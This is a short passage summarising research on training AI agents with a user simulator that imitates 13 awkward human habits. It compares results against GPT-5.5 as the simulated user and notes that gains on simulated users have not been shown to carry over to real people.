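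Phan and colleagues also built a user model that imitates 13 awkward habits of real people, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a question properly. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, on all nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. They didn't test these agents with people, though, and in Suh and colleagues' experiment, a 12-point gain with an unfamiliar simulated user didn't lead people to prefer the assistant.
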